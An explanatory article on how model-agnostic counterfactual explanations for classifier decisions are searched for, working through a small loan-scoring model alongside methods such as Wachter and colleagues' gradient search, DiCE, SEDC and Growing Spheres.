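# Model-agnostic counterfactual explanations: how they are searched for and what the search guarantees

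## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what makes a method model-agnostic?

A counterfactual explanation is a statement that a decision would have been different if certain facts about the case had been different. Machine learning researchers use the term mainly for decisions that a statistical model makes or strongly influences, such as whether a bank approves a loan, a recruiter offers an interview, or a prisoner gets parole. The model may be too complicated for anyone to follow, and its owner may not want to publish it. A counterfactual explanation avoids both problems because it concerns only the model's inputs and outputs.

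*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gave the idea the form that most later work starts from. In its example, a lender turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year and explains, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." David Martens and Foster Provost had already looked for changes that would flip a model's output in 2013. They searched for words whose removal would stop a web page from being classified as "adult", but their procedure does not extend easily to quantities such as income.

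### A loan model small enough to check by hand

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of decisions. The items in the description are its features. Many classifiers work in two steps: they compute a number from the features, the score, and then compare the score with a threshold. Suppose a lender scores applicants on yearly income, outstanding debt and type of employment, with money in thousands of pounds:

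score = 0.02 × income + 0.3 (if an employee) − 0.05 × debt

The lender grants the loan if the applicant scores 0.8 or more. A self-employed applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 4 scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the lender refuses.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches. This model's boundary is simple enough to write down. A self-employed applicant reaches 0.8 when income equals 40 + 2.5 × debt, and an employee reaches it when income equals 25 + 2.5 × debt. With a debt of 4, that means an income of 50 for the self-employed and 35 for employees. Nobody can write down the boundary of a large neural network this way, so a program has to search for it.

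Write x for the applicant's actual input, f for the classifier and y′ for the decision the applicant wants. A counterfactual is an input x′ for which f(x′) = y′, and an x′ that meets this condition is valid. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, define the whole set of such inputs for a yes-or-no model: every input that gets the opposite prediction from x. The set is usually enormous and most of it is useless, since an income of a million would also secure the loan. The nearest, or optimal, counterfactual is a member of the set at the smallest distance d from the original:

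x* = argmin d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

*Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020), a review of 39 papers, states the problem in the same way. *GeCo* (Schleich and Zhang, 2021), which presents a fast search program of the same name, does too, but adds that x′ must make sense in the real world and that the person must be able to get from x to x′.

The answer depends heavily on d. The L0 distance is the number of features that change. L1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L1 and L2 mean little until the features share a scale, because a £1,000 gap in debt may be a large difference between two applicants, while the same gap in income is trivial. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the median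 distance of its values from their median. Suppose the MAD, in thousands of pounds, is 10 for income and 2 for debt. Roughly half of all applicants then have an income within £10,000 of the median. A change of employment type has no natural size, so any such change counts as 1.

Several ways of reaching a score of exactly 0.8 then compare as follows, with L1 and L2 on the MAD scale.

| Changed input | L0 | L1 | L2 |
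|---|---|---|---|
| income 50 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| employee, income 35 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| employee, debt 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.41 |
| employee, income 34, debt 3.6 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.10 |
| income 40, debt 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 2.24 |

Each distance favours a different counterfactual. L0 favours raising income alone, although it cannot separate an income of 50 from one of 500, since both change a single feature. L1 favours the employee with an income of 35. L2 favours small changes to all three features, and Wachter and colleagues saw the same tendency when they used squared L2 on law-school data. They recommend the MAD-scaled L1 distance as a sensible first choice, partly because it tends to leave most features unchanged, though for this applicant L1 changes two features where one would do. The literature calls a small overall change proximity and a small number of changed features sparsity. In the loan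 table, the closest counterfactual under L1 or L2 is not the sparsest one.

*Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) describes counterfactual explanations as partial and local. They are partial because they don't list everything the decision was based on. A lender that mentions only the income of 50 is telling the truth, but doesn't reveal that an employee would have scored 0.3 more. They are local because they hold for one person. A self-employed applicant with a debt of 10, for example, would need an income of 65. Both properties keep the explanation short enough to use, but a partial explanation can hide discrimination. In the paper's example, a woman is correctly told that she would have got the loan with a higher salary, but not that she would have got it on her current salary if she were a man.

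### What the explanation is for

Wachter and colleagues propose three aims for explaining a decision to the person it affects: to help that person understand the reasons for it, to give them grounds for contesting it, and to show them what would have to change for a better result in future.

A counterfactual can serve one of these aims and be useless for another. To understand the refusal, the applicant needs to learn that an income of 30 was too low, given everything else in the file. To contest it, the applicant needs something to dispute. If the true income is 52 and someone at the bank typed 30, the counterfactual income of 50 shows that the error decided the case. To change the result, the applicant must be able to earn 20 more, and the lender must keep using the same model. Wachter and colleagues explicitly tie this last aim to the current model. "Had you been ten years younger" gives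 an applicant nothing to act on, but it may give them grounds to complain. This is one reason Wachter and colleagues would rather have a lender give several different counterfactuals than only the nearest one.

### Closest possible worlds

The nearest counterfactual is what philosophers call the "closest possible world" in which the decision is the desired one, an idea that goes back to David Lewis. In his 1973 account, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in the worlds that most resemble our own among those where A is true. His *Ordering Semantics* defines a closest A-world as one where A holds and no other A-world is closer to the actual world. Asher and colleagues apply this account to classifiers by treating each possible input as a world and the distance between inputs as the measure of resemblance. Wachter and colleagues also draw on the theory of knowledge,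 where Robert Nozick and others held that a person knows p only if she would not believe p if p were false. They adapt the condition to say that if S would not believe p if q were false, then q explains S's belief in p. When S is a classifier, the claim is about what the classifier would return, whether or not that output is right about the applicant, so the proposal needs no causal model of the world. Anyone who can run the classifier can check the claim by entering an income of 50, keeping the debt and employment type fixed, and reading the result. Wachter and colleagues add that accurate causal models are hard to build and hard to explain to a lay audience, and that it makes sense to treat the features separately when auditing a file for errors, since an error in the debt column doesn't change the income column.

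That argument seems sufficient for understanding and contesting a decision, but it is weaker for changing the result, because someone who gives up self-employment for a job will probably see their income and debt change too. Wachter and colleagues partly concede this when they suggest calculating a change of income together with a change of career, so that the counterfactual describes a realistic world.

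Despite the shared vocabulary, Lewis's test also covers all the closest worlds, whereas a counterfactual search typically returns one input. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, explain that a single changed input shows that the decision can change, while an explanation in Lewis's sense includes every input that changes the decision at the minimum distance. For the loan applicant under L0, the phrase "an income of at least 50" describes all of these inputs. In general, the set can be exponentially large or infinite.

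Similarity between worlds is also vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) cites Quine's example of Caesar commanding in the Korean War, where he would have used either the atom bomb or catapults, depending on what the speaker keeps fixed. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) applies this to automated decisions, arguing that a psychological theory of how people compare possible worlds doesn't settle the ethical question of which worlds ought to count as similar. In the loan table, for example, a lender that prefers L0 tells the applicant to earn more, while one that prefers L1 advises finding an employer.

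### Who looks inside the black box

A black box, in this literature, is a model whose inner workings are hidden or too complicated to follow. In the title of the 2017 paper, "without opening the black box" refers to what the recipient is told. The method itself does look inside the model, because it uses the model's gradients, the rates at which the output responds to small changes in each input. Earlier work on explanation, as Wachter and colleagues describe it, tried to convey the internal state or logic of an algorithm, which in a modern network may mean millions of interlocking values. Their proposal conveys only how the decision depended on outside facts. An applicant who is told the figure of 50 learns nothing about the weights 0.02, 0.3 and 0.05, and need not even know that the lender computes a score. This helps a lender protect trade secrets, and the applicant doesn't need to learn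 any statistics.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes feature-importance explanations as assigning each feature a single weight, often by fitting a simpler model around the case, which leaves the recipient to work out what change would have been enough to alter the decision. A counterfactual explanation names such a change, but it does not measure how much each feature contributed to the original decision.

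### Three meanings of "model-agnostic"

Even if the recipient does not need to see the model, the explainer may need some access to it. The term "model-agnostic" causes confusion here because authors apply it to methods that need quite different amounts of access.

In the strictest sense, a model-agnostic method needs only a model's predictions. It repeatedly submits an input and reads the output, and each submission is called a query. Schleich and Zhang reserve "black-box" for this situation, in which the classifier is available only as an oracle that returns an outcome for any input. Such a method runs on any model, including one that a company rents out over the internet and will not disclose.

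A looser use of "model-agnostic" includes methods that need gradients. For the loan model, the gradients are 0.02 for income and −0.05 for debt. These show that more income and less debt both help, and by how much per thousand pounds. Neural networks and logistic regression have gradients that can guide a search this way, but a decision tree does not, because its output stays flat and then jumps.

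The broadest use of "model-agnostic" covers methods that need the model's full code but accept many types of model. MACE, Karimi and colleagues' system, has "model-agnostic" in its name. It translates the model into a logical formula, so it needs the model written out as a program. It is agnostic in that the program can encode a decision tree, a random forest, a logistic regression or a neural network, and MACE doesn't need gradients.

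Schleich and Zhang complain that several systems advertised as black-box require access to the classifier's code, and they introduce a middle class for them:

- **Black-box** methods use predictions alone. Their examples are CERTIFAI, which runs a genetic algorithm, and Google's What-If Tool, which looks for counterfactuals only among the records of a fixed dataset.
- **Gray-box** methods have access to the model's code. Both the gradient method of Wachter and colleagues and MACE belong here.
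- **White-box** methods exploit the structure of one class of models and generally cannot move to another, as with a system that explains only neural networks for image classification.

The gray-box class groups two methods that have little in common except that both need more than predictions. Verma and colleagues instead divide methods by whether they need the model's complete internals, its gradients or only its prediction function, and they list the method of Wachter and colleagues under gradients, for differentiable models only. Their scheme is more useful for checking whether a method will run on a particular model, while the GeCo scheme shows what a model's owner would have to hand over. Of the 29 algorithms Verma and colleagues compare, ten work strictly from predictions, two more can do so as an option, nine need gradients and eight need the complete internals. Their remark that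 counterfactual explanations are applicable to black-box models is therefore fair as a description of the explanations, but not of most of the algorithms that generate them.

Whether an explainer should use only the model's predictions depends on who is explaining. A lender explaining its own decisions normally has access to the model. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that full access is more realistic for explainers, and that query-only access is more common for attackers, who look for small changes that fool a classifier; research in the two fields has tended to assume the reverse. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) recommends a method built for the specific model whenever its internals are available, because finding good counterfactuals for a black box can be very difficult. For example, if the loan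 model returns only "granted" or "refused", it might refuse both an applicant with an income of 31 and one with an income of 49. Neither answer shows that the second applicant is close to approval, or even that income is the right thing to change.

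## How does the method of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell work?

Finding the nearest counterfactual is a constrained problem: make the distance from x as small as possible while the model still gives the desired decision. The optimisers that train neural networks don't take constraints of this kind. They take a single number and push it down. Wachter and colleagues therefore move the constraint into the number:

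min over x′, max over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score and y′ is a target score, whereas the previous section used the same letters for decisions. The squared term penalises missing the target, d is the distance, and λ sets how much that penalty counts relative to the distance. Training a network adjusts its weights until the error on fixed data is small, while this search adjusts the data and keeps the weights fixed. Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser capable of training the model seemed to work equally well for the search.

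The maximum over λ makes the formula equivalent to the constrained problem of finding the closest input whose score equals y′. If x′ misses the target, the penalty grows without limit as λ grows, so x′ cannot be the solution. If x′ hits the target exactly, the penalty is zero for every λ and only the distance is left to minimize.

### From the formula to a program

No program can use an infinite λ, so the search works towards it in stages:

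1. Choose a target score, a tolerance ε and a low value of λ.
2. Fill in x′ with random values.
3. Hold λ fixed and minimise the objective over x′. Wachter and colleagues use Adam, a common form of gradient descent. It works out which way is downhill for each feature, takes a short step, and repeats, adapting the step size as it goes.
4. Compare f(x′) with y′. If the gap is larger than ε, raise λ and go back to step 3, starting from the current x′.
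5. Run the whole procedure again from other random values and keep the best result.

Dandl and Molnar, in a textbook chapter on the method, write the test in step 4 as |f(x′) − y′| ≤ ε. The user picks the tolerance ε, which has an obvious meaning, instead of having to guess a good λ. Step 5 restarts the search because gradient descent can settle in a local minimum, where the loss is lower than at nearby points but higher than at some point further away.

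Increasing λ gradually matters because the objective gets harder to minimise as λ grows. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, compares its shape at large λ to a deep, narrow valley along the decision boundary. In the loan model with λ at 10,000, an income of 49 instead of 50 leaves the score 0.02 short, which adds 10,000 × 0.02² = 4 to the objective and saves only 0.1 in distance. An optimiser has to move along the valley in small steps, since a step slightly off course raises the objective sharply. For linear models, Russell, a co-author of the original proposal, dropped the penalty and kept the constraint explicit, using integer programming.

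Software implementations depart from the original method in various ways. *Counterfactual Instances*, part of the documentation for the open-source explanation library Alibi, describes a version that applies λ to the distance instead of the penalty. The program first sweeps λ from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻¹⁰ to find where counterfactuals exist, then uses bisection to find the largest λ that still yields one. It always starts from x rather than a random point. If the user can supply only a prediction function, the program estimates the gradient by changing each feature slightly and running the model again. This takes at least one extra query per feature at every step. The function must also return probabilities, because a small change in a feature will almost never alter a bare "granted" or "refused".

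### The loan applicant, worked through

The self-employed applicant from the first section has an income of 30, a debt of 4 and a score of 0.4, and needs a score of 0.8, which we set as the target. We keep employment fixed and use the L1 distance, dividing each change by the feature's MAD, which is 10 for income and 2 for debt.

Income and debt now compete on equal terms. Raising income by one MAD adds 0.2 to the score, while cutting debt by one MAD adds only 0.1, and each costs 1 in distance. The search therefore leaves debt alone. If u is the rise in income, the objective is

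λ (0.02u − 0.4)² + u/10

Setting its derivative to zero gives 0.02u − 0.4 = −2.5/λ, and so

u = 20 − 125/λ

This holds once λ exceeds 6.25. Below that, any change adds more to the distance than it takes off the penalty, so the best x′ is the original application.

| λ | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30.00 | 0.4000 |
| 10 | 37.50 | 0.5500 |
| 50 | 47.50 | 0.7500 |
| 250 | 49.50 | 0.7900 |
| 1,000 | 49.88 | 0.7975 |
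| 10,000 | 49.99 | 0.7998 |

The lender refuses every application in this table. The shortfall in the score is 2.5/λ, which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, so a search that targets the threshold itself always stops just short of it. With a tolerance of 0.01, the program would stop at an income of 49.5 and report success, but an applicant who followed the advice exactly would be refused again.

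Setting the target slightly above the threshold solves this problem. With a target of 0.81, income becomes 50.5 − 125/λ, which reaches 50 when λ is 250. The recommended income can then be up to £500 higher than necessary. Alibi's default settings have a much larger margin. The target probability for the desired class is 1, with a tolerance of 0.05, so the counterfactual needs a probability of about 0.95 even when 0.5 would be enough to change the decision. Users can lower the target to get a counterfactual closer to the decision boundary.

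Squaring the gap causes a less obvious problem, because it penalises a score above the target as much as one below it. Suppose another self-employed applicant has an income of 38 and a debt of 4, for a score of 0.56. Becoming an employee with the same income and debt would raise the score to 0.86 and get them the loan, at a distance of 1. But 0.86 is 0.06 above the target of 0.8, so as λ grows the search also lowers the income to 35, which raises the distance to 1.3. Staying self-employed and earning 50 has a distance of only 1.2, so the search returns that and misses the nearest counterfactual. Russell replaces the equation with an inequality because changing a category can move an input past the boundary, not just up to it.

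### How the choice of distance changes the answer

The loan model also shows what happens without scaling. If employment is held fixed and the ordinary Euclidean distance replaces the MAD-scaled L1 distance, the search arrives at an income of about 32.8 and a debt of about −2.9 as λ grows. A £1,000 change in debt affects the score two and a half times as much as a £1,000 change in income, but the unscaled distance weights both changes equally, so the search keeps reducing debt below zero. Preventing debt from going below zero gives an income of 40 and no debt. Dividing by the MAD first gives an income of 46 and a debt of 2.4 without that constraint.

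Wachter and colleagues had the same difficulty with data on law students. They trained a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 20 units each, to predict first-year grades from a student's earlier grade average, law school entrance exam score (LSAT) and race, which the dataset records as 0 for white and 1 for black. They then searched for changes that would give each of five students a predicted score of 0, which is the average. For students predicted to score above the average, the counterfactual therefore describes a worse result.

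Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell first used the unscaled squared Euclidean distance, and the search assigned race the values 0.3, 0.9, −0.3, −0.4 and −1.0. They then ran the search once with race held at 0 and once with it held at 1, and kept the closer result. Capping race between 0 and 1 would have removed the negative values but left the fractions. The grades still didn't make sense after this change. The table below shows three of the five students, with grade average first and exam score second. The last three columns give the counterfactuals with race held at 0 or 1.

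| Student | Original | Unscaled, squared L2 | Scaled, squared L2 | MAD-scaled L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, above average | 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| White, below average | 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |
| Black, below average | 2.4, 28.5 | 4.8, 29.4, white | 2.6, 35.7, white | 2.4, 35.8, white |

A grade average of 8.4 is impossible on a scale that normally ends at 4. Exam scores vary by tens of points and grade averages by fractions of one, so an unscaled distance counts a huge change in grades as small. Scaling the features brings the grades back into range. Race needs a separate remedy, because a search that treated it as a continuous number returned values such as 0.1 and 0.2 even with the MAD-scaled L1 distance.

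The L1 column is also the sparsest, because the grade average doesn't change. That is partly why Wachter and colleagues favour this distance, which they kept in the version that the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology* published in 2018. Dandl and Molnar object that L1 does not favour sparse solutions, since raising ten features by 1 gives the same distance as raising one feature by 10. Both points are right. L1 does not depend on how a change is spread across features, but the tenth unit of a change adds no more distance than the first, so the search can put the whole change into the feature that moves the score most per unit, which is income in the loan model. Under squared L2, each further unit adds more distance than the one before, so the search also changes debt a little. L1 loses its advantage only when several features move the score equally per unit.

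Their second experiment used the same kind of network with more features. It took eight inputs, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and returned a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of diabetes in women of Pima heritage. The search looked for changes that would give each woman a score of 0.5, using the MAD-scaled L1 distance and keeping every feature within the range seen in the training data. A program then turned the differences into sentences. According to these, the first woman would have a score of 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level were 154.3, and the second would have the same score if hers were 169.5. The third sentence changes two features, plasma glucose to 158.3 and insulin to 160.5. All three scores are 0.51 rather than 0.5, probably because λ is finite.

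These experiments show that the method can produce short, readable statements from a network that nobody could follow by hand, but they are much weaker evidence that it does so reliably. Wachter and colleagues print results for five students and three women, and they don't report how often the search fails or how far its answers are from the true nearest counterfactual.

Dividing by the MAD usually fails for a feature with two values, because more than half of the cases usually share one value, which is then the median. More than half of the deviations from the median are therefore zero, so the MAD is zero too. Any change of race in the law-school data would then make the distance infinite. The published results do change race, so the experiment must have scaled race in some other way.

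For binary features, Russell replaces the MAD with a multiple of the standard deviation. He gives the multiplier as Φ⁻¹(3/4) ≈ 1.48, where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. But Φ⁻¹(3/4) is about 0.67, and 1.48 is its reciprocal. The correct multiplier is 0.67, because the MAD of normally distributed data is 0.67 standard deviations. Using 1.48 would make every binary change count about half as much as intended.

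Whatever the multiplier, scaling by spread makes changes involving rare values count as large. Black students make up 6% of the law-school data, and Russell observes that counterfactuals that changed race were heavily penalised as a result. The choice of scale can therefore determine whether an explanation mentions race. The loan example avoids the problem by counting any change of employment as a distance of 1, which is simple but just as arbitrary.

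### Trying each category in turn

Searching once for each race is an example of how the method handles categorical features in general. It fixes them at one combination of values, searches over the continuous features, repeats this for every combination, and keeps the closest result.

The rule is easy to justify in the loan example. Suppose employment were treated as a number, 0 for self-employed and 1 for an employee, and the search could change it freely. Employment adds 0.3 to the score per unit of distance, against 0.2 for income, so the search would raise employment to 1.33 and leave everything else unchanged, but 1.33 doesn't correspond to any employment status. A cap at 1 would fix this case, but an applicant with an income of 42.5 and a debt of 4 is only 0.15 short of the threshold, and the capped search would set that person's employment to 0.5, which doesn't correspond to any status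 either.

Enumeration takes two runs. With employment held at self-employed, the search moves toward an income of 50, at a distance of 2. With employment held at employee, the score starts at 0.7 and the search moves toward an income of 35. The change in income adds 0.5 to the distance and the change of employment adds 1, for a total distance of 1.5. The program keeps the employee with an income of 35, the same counterfactual that was nearest under L1 in the first section.

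Each added feature multiplies the number of runs by the number of values it can take. Two features with five values each need 25 runs, and ten such features need 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. At one second per run, that is 113 days for a single applicant, not counting restarts. Dandl and Molnar give the example of six features with ten values each, which takes a million runs. Russell met the same problem in a real dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, where many features hold either an ordinary number or a special code, such as −9 for "no record". He estimated that enumeration would take about 4¹¹ (roughly four million) runs, and left the original method out of his comparison on that dataset.

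Enumeration takes few trials when the features don't interact. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) describes problems that separate by feature, where a program can try the values of each categorical feature on its own. Ten features with five values each then need 50 trials. An ordinary decision tree allows this because each route to an approval is a list of conditions on single features, such as "employee" and "income of at least 35", and a program that can read the tree can meet them one at a time. The loan score doesn't allow this because the income an applicant needs depends on the type of employment.

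Trees cause a different problem for the original method, which relies on gradients. Suppose a tree grants the loan whenever income is at least 50, and the applicant's income is 30. The tree's output is 0 below 50 and 1 from there on, so the gradient of the penalty is zero on both sides of the jump, however large λ is. Only the distance term then moves x′, and it moves it back toward x. A search that starts at 30 stays there. One that starts at 80 already has an approval, but the distance term moves it down past 50, and it also ends at 30. A random forest averages many trees, so its output has more and smaller steps, but it is just as flat between them.

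Estimating the gradient from small changes to the input helps only if one of those changes crosses a step in the model's prediction. Interpretable Machine Learning's *Counterfactual Explanations (CEs)*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, presents the method with Nelder–Mead, an optimiser that compares values of the objective and needs no gradient. This lets the method run on a tree, but if all the points Nelder–Mead compares lie on the same flat stretch of the prediction, their objective values differ only because of their distance from the original input.

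### Several counterfactuals instead of one

Wachter and colleagues want a lender to offer several counterfactuals. These come from the random restarts, because different runs may end in different local minima, and each minimum can serve as a separate explanation.

Whether this works depends on the shape of the model. For a linear score such as the lender's, Russell points out that the objective is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and has only one minimum, so every restart with employment fixed at self-employed leads to the same income of 50. With a neural network, the objective may have many minima, but two runs can still end at the same one, or at two that differ by a few pounds.

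Russell's remedy is to ban changes that earlier counterfactuals have used and search again. He applied it to the same five law students, with a logistic regression in place of the network. For the two above-average white students, Wachter and colleagues' single counterfactuals had changed only the exam score. Russell's lists showed that being black would also have put both students below average. The models differ, so the comparison isn't direct, but it shows how one nearest counterfactual can leave out a dependence that a second or third reveals.

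DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, builds variety into the objective. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, search for k counterfactuals c₁, …, c_k at once by minimising

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first two terms are averages over the set. As before, yloss penalises wrong predictions and dist keeps the changes small. The third term rewards variety. K is a k × k matrix whose entry for cᵢ and cⱼ is 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), so identical counterfactuals have a similarity of 1 and distant ones a similarity near 0. The determinant of K is 0 if any two counterfactuals coincide, and it approaches 1 as they all move apart. The idea comes from determinantal point processes, probability models that give higher probability to subsets of unlike items.

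For two counterfactuals at distance D, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)². The next table gives the loss for pairs of valid counterfactuals for the loan applicant, with λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, the values Mothilal and colleagues chose. It uses the distance from the loan example and treats yloss as zero.

| Pair | Mean distance from x | det(K) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| employee on 35, twice | 1.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
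| employee on 35; employee on 45 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| employee on 35; employee with debt 2 | 1.75 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| employee on 35; self-employed on 50 | 1.75 | 0.92 | −0.04 |

The last pair scores highest, and it offers the applicant two distinct routes. The second pair is less useful because its second member repeats the advice of the first and adds a needless £10,000. It still scores far better than a duplicate because the determinant measures only distance, and exaggerating a change increases distance just as finding a new one does. Mothilal and colleagues mention this risk, and the distance term is meant to limit it.

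DiCE also changes the prediction loss, using a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z × logit), where the logit is the network's raw output before it becomes a probability, and z is 1 or −1 depending on which class the person wants. The loss is zero whenever the probability of the desired class is about 0.73 or higher. For the applicant with an income of 38, a one-sided penalty like this would leave the income unchanged after the switch to employee, whereas the squared penalty lowered it to 35.

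DiCE also avoids enumeration. It represents each category as its own number between 0 and 1, adds a penalty to make the numbers for a feature sum to 1, and at the end picks the category with the largest number. This takes one search instead of millions, but the final rounding changes the input, and the model may not give the rounded version the same prediction. A separate step then makes the result sparser by restoring continuous features that changed only slightly to their original values, for as long as the decision holds. Both λ₁ and λ₂ stay fixed for everyone, because Mothilal and colleagues thought it problematic to give people explanations produced under different settings. The search therefore can't raise the penalty for missing the target prediction when an input is hard to move across the decision boundary.

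Mothilal and colleagues tested the determinant against random restarts on four datasets, covering income, two kinds of credit and bail, with 500 cases from each. They asked for up to ten counterfactuals per case and counted only those that were valid and distinct. DiCE returned nearly the full number on every dataset. On loans from the lending platform LendingClub, random restarts did too, but their counterfactuals lay close together, and DiCE's were up to eleven times as diverse in their continuous features. On the bail data, which has one continuous feature, none of the methods without a diversity term found more than six for any case. On some data, local minima can therefore provide many counterfactuals, but not much variety. DiCE's counterfactuals are more varied, but they lie further from the original case.

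It is less clear whether the extra variety helps anyone understand the model. Mothilal and colleagues used a very simple classifier as a stand-in for a human reader. They trained it only on the original case and its counterfactuals, then checked how well it predicted the model's decisions on similar cases. DiCE's sets usually did better than LIME, a method that fits a linear model around the case. They did about as well as the sets from random restarts, except on the LendingClub data. Using two counterfactuals seemed to work nearly as well as using ten.

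DiCE is still in regular use. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) builds on its definition, and *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) adapts its determinant into a penalty of 1 − det(K), which differs from −det(K) only by a constant. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) uses DiCE as a baseline and calls it model-agnostic. DiCE is model-agnostic only in the looser sense that includes gradient methods, because Mothilal and colleagues assume a differentiable model. In 2019 they left a version for fully black-box models to future work.

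The examples from Mothilal and colleagues show that counterfactuals can be far apart by a distance measure without offering what a borrower would call variety. One LendingClub applicant, whom the model predicted would default, received four counterfactuals that differ in income, length of employment, home ownership and the purpose of the loan. But all four also raise the applicant's loan grade from D to A or B, and LendingClub assigns that grade, so the applicant can't act on any of them as it stands. Mothilal and colleagues expect users or domain experts to prevent this by naming the features that can't change, which the search then holds constant.

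## How can counterfactuals be searched for with predictions alone?

Without a gradient, a program can find out whether a change helps only by running the model on the changed input. It can't try every combination of changes, since even 20 yes-or-no features have more than a million. The methods below differ mainly in where they start. Some work outward from the person's own case, some begin with a recorded case that received the desired decision, and others keep a population of candidates and improve it round by round. Some use the model's score, while others need only its decision.

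### Removing words one at a time

Martens and Provost's search for words on web pages goes by the name SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification). The only change it allows is to remove a word. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, describe the search in this way:

1. Remove each word on its own and record the model's score. If a removal changes the class, return that word and stop.
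2. Otherwise, take the set of removed words that has moved the score furthest towards the other class. At first this is a single word. Form new sets by adding each of the remaining words to it in turn.
3. Score the new sets. If one of them changes the class, return it and stop.
4. Otherwise go back to step 2, choosing the best of all the sets not yet extended. Give up at a preset limit.

Computer scientists call this best-first search. Ramon and colleagues set the limit at 50 rounds, 30 words or two minutes.

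For a linear model, the first set of words that SEDC finds is also the smallest possible, because each word adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever other words are present. Removing the k words with the largest contributions therefore lowers the score at least as much as removing any other k words, so if that doesn't change the class, no other set of that size will. Suppose four words contribute 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 to a page's score of 1.3, and the model labels a page "adult" at 0.5 or above. Removing any one word leaves the score at 0.8 or higher, so SEDC removes the 0.5 word and then the 0.4 word, which lowers the score to 0.4 and changes the label.

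In a nonlinear model, the effect of removing a word can depend on which other words have been removed, so the guarantee no longer holds. SEDC may reach its limit without finding an explanation, or return a set that includes unnecessary words. Ramon and colleagues found that SEDC failed to produce explanations for some nonlinear models. They propose an alternative, LIME-C, which ranks the words with LIME and removes them in order until the class changes. LIME-C was usually slower than SEDC, but its running time varied less.

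An exhaustive search would avoid these failures, but it can be slow and run out of memory. Ramon and colleagues timed one on a model that predicts a viewer's gender from the films they have watched. For a user who had watched 34 films, the smallest explanation removed six. There are about 1.7 million ways to remove up to six films out of 34, and the search took 117 minutes. SEDC would test only 34 + 33 + 32 + 31 + 30 + 29 = 189 sets if it never had to backtrack. For a user with 151 films, the exhaustive search ran out of memory after going through the more than 20 million sets of four.

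A later version of SEDC handles tabular data by replacing a value with the feature's average or most common category. If the average income were 40, it could change the loan applicant's income to 40, but never to the 50 that a self-employed applicant needs.

### Searching in widening shells

Growing Spheres works with numbers directly. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, designed it for someone who has no training data and knows nothing about the model. It needs the decision but not the score:

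1. Draw n random points within a small distance η of the case. If the model gives any of them the other decision, halve η and draw again, until none of them gets it.
2. Draw n points from a shell of thickness η around that ball, then from the next shell out, and so on. Stop at the first shell that contains a point with the other decision, and keep the nearest such point.
3. Reset the smallest change to its original value. If the new decision still holds, reset the next smallest, and continue. Stop when a reset brings back the original decision, and return the last point before that happened.

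The second stage should make the explanation shorter, because a random point almost always differs from the original in every feature. Laugel and colleagues tried the method on a random forest that uses 58 features to predict whether an article on the website Mashable will be shared more than 1,400 times. For one article that the forest classified as unpopular, the explanation changed only two features, both measures of how often people had shared related material.

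In the loan example, the second stage misses a counterfactual that changes only one feature. Employment stays fixed because Growing Spheres handles only numerical features. On the MAD scale, the nearest approved point by straight-line distance has £16,000 more income and £1,600 less debt, at a distance of 1.79. With small shells and enough samples, the first stage ends very close to this point. The second stage then tries resetting debt, the smaller change. An income of £46,000 with a debt of £4,000 scores only 0.72, so the lender refuses and the search stops. Resetting income instead would also fail, with a score of 0.48. The counterfactual is minimal because neither change can be undone alone, but it changes two features when £20,000 more income would have been enough.

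This answer is wrong by the method's own standard. Laugel and colleagues define the cost of a counterfactual as its L2 distance plus γ times the number of changed features, and they set γ to 1 in the Mashable experiment. The two-feature answer has a cost of 1.79 + 2 = 3.79, while raising income alone has a cost of 2 + 1 = 3. The program misses the lower-cost answer because it minimises distance first and only then tries to drop features.

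The result may not even be minimal. Suppose the nearest sampled point combines a change to income with a larger change to a feature that the model ignores. The program tries to undo the smaller change first, which is the one to income. When that fails, it stops and leaves the useless change in the explanation.

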